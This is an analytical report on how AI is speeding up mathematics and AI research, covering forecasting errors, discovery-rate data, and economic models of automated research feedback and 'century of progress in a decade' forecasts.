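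The exponent for matrix multiplication stood at about 2.371 in 2024. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI reported a method with an exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and one that reached 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. At the average pace after 2010, people would have needed about 700 years to get that far. Human researchers soon re-proved the October result in other ways and extended it to more number systems. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes out the method as an explicit procedure.

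Then on 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to shrink a kind of network that tests whether a list contains any repeats. The network ends up smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist. OpenAI formalized the result in Lean. An outside group successfully rebuilt it, and two proof kernels accepted the rebuild (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

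Many researchers had expected the exponent to be exactly 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. Aaronson had doubted them, but was still shocked that anyone could prove the exponent is more than 2.

A large improvement, from 2.371 to 2.25, was still possible before 2026, even though the long stall made difficulty look as if it was rising very steeply (a high β). People had mostly been refining one family of methods, and the AI used a different approach, based on how computers multiply polynomials. Antibiotic researchers faced a similar situation when soil screening stopped yielding new drugs. A β estimated from an exhausted method can therefore be far too high for whoever finds the next method, though nobody can count on there being one.

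### What forecasters expected

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. One of Todd's own forecasts was for FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems with known answers.

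The table compares some forecasts with what happened. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The Unique Games Conjecture is that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Its row comes from the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

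| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium problem in about 2054 (median) | AI solved two in autumn 2026 |
| Todd, from August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance that AI solves a Millennium-type problem by December 2027 | AI solved two in autumn 2026 |
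| Gasarch, January 2026 | A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture takes 10 to 20 years | It took 7 months |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% chance that anyone solves another Millennium problem by the end of the year | Riemann hypothesis, 20 November |
| Terence Tao, mathematician, 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | 20 November 2026 |

OpenAI solved the other Millennium problem in the table, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. In 2016 Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2026. That forecast turned out to be right, but after ten more years without a proof he had already postponed his estimate by a decade or two. Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that as late as 19 November a dinner guest asked him whether AI was still several years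 from proving the hypothesis, and that he woke up to the news of the proof.

Some people expected too much. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August 2026 that AI would settle about 99% of current open questions by the end of the year, with at least a million proved conjectures. OpenAI's 722 papers in October fell far short of that.

Most of these forecasters were wrong about when AI would become good at mathematics, which doesn't mean they were wrong about how hard the problems are. The results also can't be used to estimate β or the duplication penalty (λ), because the companies have not published how much computing all their attempts used, including the failed ones. But the errors show that "decades away" can mean very little when the estimate assumes human researchers and the problem needs only more thinking.

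### Has discovery sped up overall?

A few famous proofs could hide an ordinary year everywhere else. METR therefore compared the rate of discovery in 2026 with earlier years, whether or not anyone credited AI. These are some of its figures:

| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
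| Security flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems | just under 2 a year | 3, one of them partial |
| Improvement in the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points a year | no clear change |

Software security sped up the most. On a yearly basis, people and AI reported flaws in OpenSSL about 11 times as fast as in 2025, and in Firefox nearly three times as fast. But reports of more serious flaws generally grew more slowly, as did the number of flaws attackers were known to have used. In one database, that number rose by 10% in half a year, while all reported flaws rose by 45%. Companies also spent heavily on looking for flaws, so some of the increase came from extra effort.

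METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but by how much was hard to measure. The number of papers doubled, but that is weak evidence of their value. Green's list is a better test because he chose the problems before AI could solve them. Even at the old rate, though, there would be about a one in ten chance of three solutions in seven or eight months.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running optimisation efforts, such as making a chess program stronger or training a small language model faster, although AI had made a few contributions. METR found this puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January 2026 that a simple model, using very little computing power, beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. METR suggests that AI may be worse at some kinds of task, or that companies may keep their best improvements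 secret. Attempts at most of these tasks are easy to score, so fast, easy checking doesn't guarantee faster progress.

METR's verdict on mathematics is out of date because its note came before the solution to Navier–Stokes, the October papers and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The trend has also changed completely in one of the seven optimisation efforts. METR saw no sign of acceleration in the matrix exponent, but AI lowered it by 0.12 within about two months.

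### From theorems to technology

The solved problems are a selected sample. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called the ten results the company published in August "a selection", and nobody outside the company knows how many other problems its models failed to solve. Counting announcements therefore exaggerates how likely AI is to solve any particular problem. Selection doesn't account for the Riemann hypothesis result, though, because mathematicians had named the problem as a central goal for more than a century.

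The most important problem still open is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Most researchers believe no fast method exists, which would mean P and NP are different.

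According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic version of this claim on 23 November, a version researchers had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. The algebraic version concerns two ways of adding up products from a grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in some minus signs. Computers calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the work needed for the permanent eventually outgrows every fixed power of the grid's size. This proven minimum is still far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes for an n-by-n grid.

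Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. After that week's results, Aaronson wrote that a proof now felt close. Lance Fortnow, also a complexity theorist, advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Both know the field well, so an outsider has little reason to be confident either way. After this year's forecasts, calling a proof "decades away" does little to support Fortnow's view, but success on the warm-up problem is also weak evidence that a proof is near.

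A theorem is finished once someone has proved it, but a technology still has to work in use. Even in computing, a proof may not lead directly to better technology. For grids with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would reduce the work about threefold if the methods had no overhead, but Maier expects no change to practical computing. In October OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some searches must be. 杨 notes that turning this result into useful faster programs will take much more research. The Riemann hypothesis has even less direct effect on technology, because mathematicians had long been working out what would follow if it were true.

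Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well. A model can practise on millions of problems while a computer marks the answers, which is impossible for most laboratory work. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. The slow progress in optimisation partly supports this worry.

The results should still change estimates for distant technologies, because many of these technologies depend partly on theory, software or design. The proofs make it more plausible that AI could greatly shorten the time spent thinking, but they give no reason to expect less serial time. Lean can certify a proof that nobody fully understands, but engineers have to irradiate a new reactor material to find out whether it survives years of radiation.

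## AI research: when progress adds to the research effort

AI research, like mathematics, takes place almost entirely on computers, though much of it consists of experiments that need chips and time. Progress in AI also adds to the supply of researchers, because a better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for better algorithms. How fast research effort keeps growing matters most for a technology a century away, and this feedback could supply some of that growth without new chip factories.

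Algorithms have improved quickly even with people doing most of the research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed set of chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers after a little over four years, whereas human research effort would take 115 years to grow as much.

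### How strong the feedback has to be

Feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reduce the question to one number, the return to research (r). This is how many times the supply of AI research labour doubles when accumulated research doubles.

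Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, no work overlaps, and the first doubling of accumulated research takes a year. The second doubling takes twice as much work. If the number of AI researchers has also doubled, the second doubling takes another year, and progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If the number has more than doubled, the second doubling takes less than a year, the third takes even less, and progress accelerates. The table compares a return of 1.2 with a return of 0.8.

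| Doubling of accumulated research | AI researchers afterwards, r = 1.2 | Time taken, r = 1.2 | AI researchers afterwards, r = 0.8 | Time taken, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.3 times the start | 12 months | 1.7 times the start | 12 months |
| Second | 5.3 times | 10.4 months | 3.0 times | 13.8 months |
| Third | 12 times | 9.1 months | 5.3 times | 15.8 months |
| Fourth | 28 times | 7.9 months | 9.2 times | 18.2 months |
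| Fifth | 64 times | 6.9 months | 16 times | 20.9 months |

At a return of 1.2, the five doublings take just under four years, and the growth rate doubles over that time. At 0.8, they take nearly seven years, and the growth rate halves. A return below 1 rules out runaway growth, but even a return of 0.8 produces 16 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, an increase that human research effort would take about 70 years to match.

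In terms of the research equation, r is λ divided by β if the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. Progress therefore accelerates if β is lower than λ. For comparison, the US economy's β of 3.1 would give an r of only about 0.3.

No return can stay above 1 forever, because even at a constant 1.2, doubling times would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Davidson and colleagues give the human population as an example of acceleration that ended. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million. Later doublings took less and less time, because more people also found more ways to grow food. The doubling to 6.4 billion took 40 years, but growth has since slowed. Genewein and colleagues expect AI progress to level off eventually too, but nobody knows how far it would get first.

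### Estimates of the return

Economists estimate r by comparing how fast programs in some field became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. If effort doubled while the programs became 2.3 times as efficient, r is 1.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects these estimates and adds one of its own, in the last row:

| What researchers were improving | Estimated r | Range |
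|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition, with adjustments for gains in ability and limits on experiments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the computing power needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so past data cannot show whether the feedback would accelerate. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated about a 50% chance that it would, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

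The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. The measures of effort are crude too. Two of the estimates count the people who published papers in a field, so the result depends on how the field is defined.

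Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also calculate how quickly progress might accelerate in a fully automated laboratory. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

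A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is the opposite of a duplication penalty. If λ is 0.75 and β is lower in proportion, so that r stays the same, the calculation still shows acceleration, but it is slower, with the tenfold speed-up taking about two and a half years.

### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

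Those calculations assume that AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. Their condition depends on the product of three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They measure a model's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

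| Elasticity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Rise in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% rise in research effort, over the long run | 1 |
| Response of capabilities to efficiency | Rise in capabilities for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 |
| Response of research effort to capabilities | Rise in research effort for each 1% rise in capabilities | Roughly 0.09, and 0.15 needed |

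Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Research effort combines human and AI researchers with computing power for experiments. The return to research is 1 because efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year. The economists define capabilities as an exponential function of the index, so the last elasticity is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra index point.

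If the product of the three is greater than 1, acceleration sustains itself. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Unless those points at least double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%, the next doubling of efficiency will take longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

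The economists roughly estimate the current value at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported getting four times as much done with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by only about 50%, so the feedback by itself would fade.

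The estimate of a fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own guesses and covers only their labour, not the experiments. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are likely approaching the threshold. The return to research may have changed too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, efficiency would also have to grow faster to keep the return at 1.

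AI laboratories are still adding chips and staff, so AI can speed up progress well before the feedback reaches this threshold. The feedback could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will improve some parts of model training more than others. If software already uses half of a chip's potential, AI can at most double its efficiency. The parts that AI does not improve would then limit overall progress, as bench work does in experimental science.

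### More AI researchers or more able ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that weak researchers, however many there are, cannot always replace an excellent one. For example, Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and no number of first-year computer science students would have done the same work better. Most models of the feedback assume such replacement is always possible, because they treat research labour as a single quantity.

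The paper therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, the paper counts that as a gain in efficiency, though people don't usually use the word that way.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of tasks, the tasks left to people become weak links that limit research output. If people still have to do half of the tasks, and more work on one task can't make up for less on another, unlimited computing power can only double research output, just as instant desk work only doubles the pace of a laboratory project that is half bench work. In the paper's main calibration, where plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce work on others, the limit is about sixfold.

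If AI can do more research tasks but does not become more efficient, the available computing power limits how much it adds to research. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but works no faster, the laboratory has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers at most, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. The feedback therefore accelerates without limit only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

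The paper estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half of the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The paper attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the required threshold of 1.

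Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the paper's simulations, which vary the inputs over their plausible ranges. That share depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more useful result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency is also the less certain input. One estimate is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while another, which counts only gains that do not depend on model size, is about 9% a year.

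The capability figure may be less reliable than it looks, because it depends on METR's 96 test tasks resembling the real work of an AI laboratory, where goals are often vaguer. When a model completes a task half of the time, someone also still has to check which attempts succeeded.

### Too many researchers at once

The usual models of the feedback assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over.

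Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a project can use at once. The ceiling depends on tools for dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time. When research effort grew slowly, these tools usually kept up and the number of researchers limited progress, so past data contain little information about the ceiling. A forecast that leaves it out can overstate what a huge number of researchers working in parallel would achieve.

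Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for uncertainty, compared with the few thousand that leading companies employ. They calculate that the chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use all of this computing power for research. Even a tenth of that number would be an enormous increase. The data on AI research cover much faster growth than the data on crops, because AI companies' staff has more than doubled each year, but they don't include anything close to a thousandfold rise.

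Serial time and coordination limit how much AI can speed up research. Some steps must happen one after another, and only faster chips or better methods can shorten them. Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Besides not needing years of training as people do, AI researchers can share code and results instantly, and developers may learn to make the copies think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. Faster sharing and more varied thinking could raise the ceiling a great deal, though perhaps only once.

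After that, progress depends on how fast new technology raises the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than that supply but still faster than technology as a whole, progress accelerates less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, research could be permanently faster without continuing to accelerate.

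Nobody has measured which of these is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. The experiment would also give the first direct estimate of λ for a sudden rise in effort, which neither slow growth nor the crash programmes could provide. Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly in many fields.

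### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training runs of its models and the rest for experiments.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not remove this limit by themselves. If efficiency doubles, last year's experiment needs half as much computing power. But the same chips can now train a model that would have taken twice the computing power before, and a test at that new scale needs as much computing power as the old test did. A laboratory that could run ten such tests a month can still run only ten, however many researchers it has.

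However, experiments may not have to grow in step. Researchers already use small models to predict how much larger ones will behave, and AI systems could improve those predictions, choose experiments better, or concentrate on ideas that need little computing power to test. The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models, and too little public data exists to resolve it.

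Past progress in algorithms gives some reason for doubt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. The gain that did not depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold. If computing power had not grown, those years of research might have achieved very little.

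Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small ones. Both explanations fit the record, because the supply of chips never stopped growing.

Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles about every two weeks by the ninth doubling, so a laboratory could not train a new model from scratch for each improvement. It could keep improving an existing model instead, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Nobody knows the limits of either method. AI could also help to design and build more chips, but that would involve slow construction, which the software feedback avoids.

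### Tasks completed and research sped up

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, covers tasks that its researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

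EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives coding agents an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. A laboratory needs both, so writing that code could delay a project even if monitoring became fully automatic.

These figures don't measure how much faster research is going. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from better choices. Research projects also contain many tasks. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing each task in a five-task project, it will finish the project without help only about 2% of the time. This is consistent with earlier OpenAI figures in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which show that more than half of the successful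 four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

The amount of agent activity doesn't measure progress either. By October the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000. eWeek reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power by then, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents.

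OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. Someone who would accept that trade must think the remaining 60% would get at least as much done with agents as the full team would without them, so each person would be at least 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is closer to a measure of research speed than the share of tasks completed is, but it is still an opinion.

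The agents' contribution to new ideas is harder to judge. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about training. If that continues, agents are becoming able to contribute ideas, the part of research that people expected to keep longest.

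Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, and a larger share of the work does not imply an equal increase in speed.

The most direct evidence of faster research comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But there was no comparison group without AI, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)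 also warn in another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

A 1.9-fold speed-up would be large, but the feedback sustains itself only if each new model adds enough to the research effort to produce the next one faster, without extra chips or staff.

Faster progress on clearly defined tasks may also help other sciences less than it helps AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. A model could therefore become much better at training its successors without becoming much better at designing a drug or a reactor. The acceleration might still spread if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

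## Forecasts of a century's progress in a decade, and the case against them

Feedback within AI research could keep the supply of AI researchers growing for years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the effect of that growth on technology as a whole and conclude that a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not. Amodei forecasts about equally fast progress in biology. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) also expect growth to accelerate, but in the slower of their two scenarios Americans are only 13% richer in 2060 than they would have been without the acceleration. Charles Jones helped produce the estimates of β that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, so the two sides start from much the same data.

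To show how fast a century of progress in a decade would be, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

### How much research a century takes

In this forecast, a century's progress means a hundred years of progress on the default path. With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, TFP grows by 1.25% a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century. Achieving the same increase in a decade requires TFP growth of 12.5% a year.

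Without a duplication penalty, research effort would have to jump tenfold and then grow by 40% a year to keep technology advancing at ten times its usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the penalty, which raises the initial jump to 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5-fold. Ten years of 40% growth then multiplies effort by 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold, which they give as 600 or more. This assumes growth compounds once a year; continuous compounding gives nearly 1,200.

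The research equation also gives a hundred years of progress in ten if effort rises 207-fold on the first day and then keeps growing at its usual 4% a year. Effort would then end the decade at about 310 times its starting level. Without the initial jump, effort would have to grow by about 120% a year and finish at 2,700 times its starting level. Research done early in the decade counts as much as research done late, so a slow start requires a much higher finish.

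### How much research AI might supply

The decade in the forecast starts when AI reaches parity with people, meaning that it contributes as much thinking to research as all human researchers together. MacAskill and Moorhouse then give a conservative projection. Developers can no longer enlarge their training runs, because they have run out of electrical power, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own software. But algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available for running models doubles each year. Together these raise AI research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in their paper puts the conservative rise at ten-billion-fold, but their table and their calculation use ten million.)

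They calculate that this would multiply TFP by about 50, equivalent to more than 300 years of default progress. Solving the research equation exactly gives a 33-fold rise in TFP, or 280 years. Their aggressive projection, which includes a software feedback loop, raises effort by a factor of 10^14. The equation then gives about 660 years, so another ten-million-fold rise in effort adds less than 400 years.

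The conservative growth rates look defensible. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips, and the pace may not last, but it is far above the 2.5-fold in the projection. The forecast also has a wide margin, since the decade would still contain a century of progress if effort rose about 3,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold. The forecast is therefore easier to challenge on how much all that thinking could achieve without more experiments than on how fast AI gets cheaper.

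### Thinking without more experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for equipment and physical labour by giving these physical inputs a weight of 0.3 in research and thinking a weight of 0.7. If the physical inputs stay fixed, the initial jump to ten times the usual speed takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. Sustaining that speed for the decade takes nearly 10,000 times as much, or about 24,000 times with continuous compounding. Both figures are far below ten million. Even with no new laboratories, instruments or technicians for ten years, the conservative projection would still give about 170 years of progress.

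MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula implies that thinking can replace equipment without limit, which is hard to believe. This result follows from the assumption that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on progress.

At an elasticity of one half, total research input is 1 / (0.7/c + 0.3/p), where c is the amount of thinking and p the amount of physical input, both as multiples of today's. The same formula gives the speedup of a laboratory project that is 30% bench work. If thinking becomes unlimited and physical input stays at today's level, 0.7/c falls to zero and research input rises to 1/0.3, or 3.3 times its present level. With the duplication penalty, technology would at first advance about 2.5 times as fast as now.

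The table shows how much the forecast depends on this number, with λ and β as before. The years of progress are upper limits because the calculation assumes unlimited thinking from the first day.

| Elasticity between thinking and physical inputs | Largest rise in research input, physical inputs fixed | Years of progress in a decade if physical inputs grow 4% a year | If they double every 2.5 years | If they double every year |
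|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold | 14 | 30 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 21 | 42 | 109 |
| 0.7 | 17-fold | 45 | 74 | 149 |
| 0.8 | 123-fold | 88 | 122 | 199 |
| 0.9 | 51,000-fold | 236 | 271 | 349 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If physical inputs only keep growing at their usual rate, a century's progress in a decade requires an elasticity of at least 0.82. Nobody has measured the elasticity for research as a whole. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, notes that no good estimate exists even for AI research. It offers a rough guide of 0.7, which is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The figure for research might be higher, because scientists can redesign an experiment, reuse old data or simulate part of the work, or it might be lower, because even clever analysis cannot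 replace a measurement that nobody has made.

The elasticity may also change as thinking becomes more plentiful. AI researchers would presumably start with the experiments that are easiest to replace, and each further replacement would be harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of this idea that they credit to Trammell. They make the growth of technology depend on the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it, so every tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to growth. A ten-million-fold rise then lifts growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the usual rate. They concede that this is close enough to tenfold that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out rising difficulty.

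Technology would reach 13 times its usual speed only at the end of the decade, once research effort has finished rising. If effort rises steadily, the average speed over the decade is about seven times the usual rate, which gives about 70 years of progress. Accounting for rising research difficulty, with a β of 2.4, reduces that to fewer than 40 years, which would still be extraordinary for one decade but is far less than a century's progress.

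### Reasons to expect more than thinking

MacAskill and Moorhouse support their forecast with a formula, and they also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so medicine could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly. They add an important qualification in a note. A field that advances very quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did when fewer and fewer workers could feed everyone. The slow fields then make up more of the average and pull it down.

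Forecasters also expect physical inputs to grow and researchers to use them much better. At an elasticity of one half, even with unlimited thinking, a century's progress in a decade would take about 62 times the usual physical input throughout the ten years. If AI made each experiment six times as informative, laboratories would need roughly ten times their usual equipment and staff, which is a large increase but, unlike 62 times, not an absurd one.

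Robots would have to supply most of it. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and works about five times as many hours. After running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. In another, factories that can build more factories double in number about every two and a half years. If laboratories and their equipment grew at that pace, an elasticity of one half would allow 42 years of progress in the decade. A century of progress would require them to double about every year.

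MacAskill and Moorhouse think industry could eventually grow that fast or faster. But they expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They put production of humanoid robots at perhaps 10,000 in 2025, and a billion a year would be 100,000 times as many. If the elasticity is low, a century of progress in the decade after parity depends on this industrial boom starting early in that decade.

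### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, producing anything requires a fixed list of tasks, and companies automate each one when machines can do it more cheaply than people. Every task is essential, and doing more of one is a poor way to make up for doing too little of another, so the tasks that machines do badly become weak links that limit total output.

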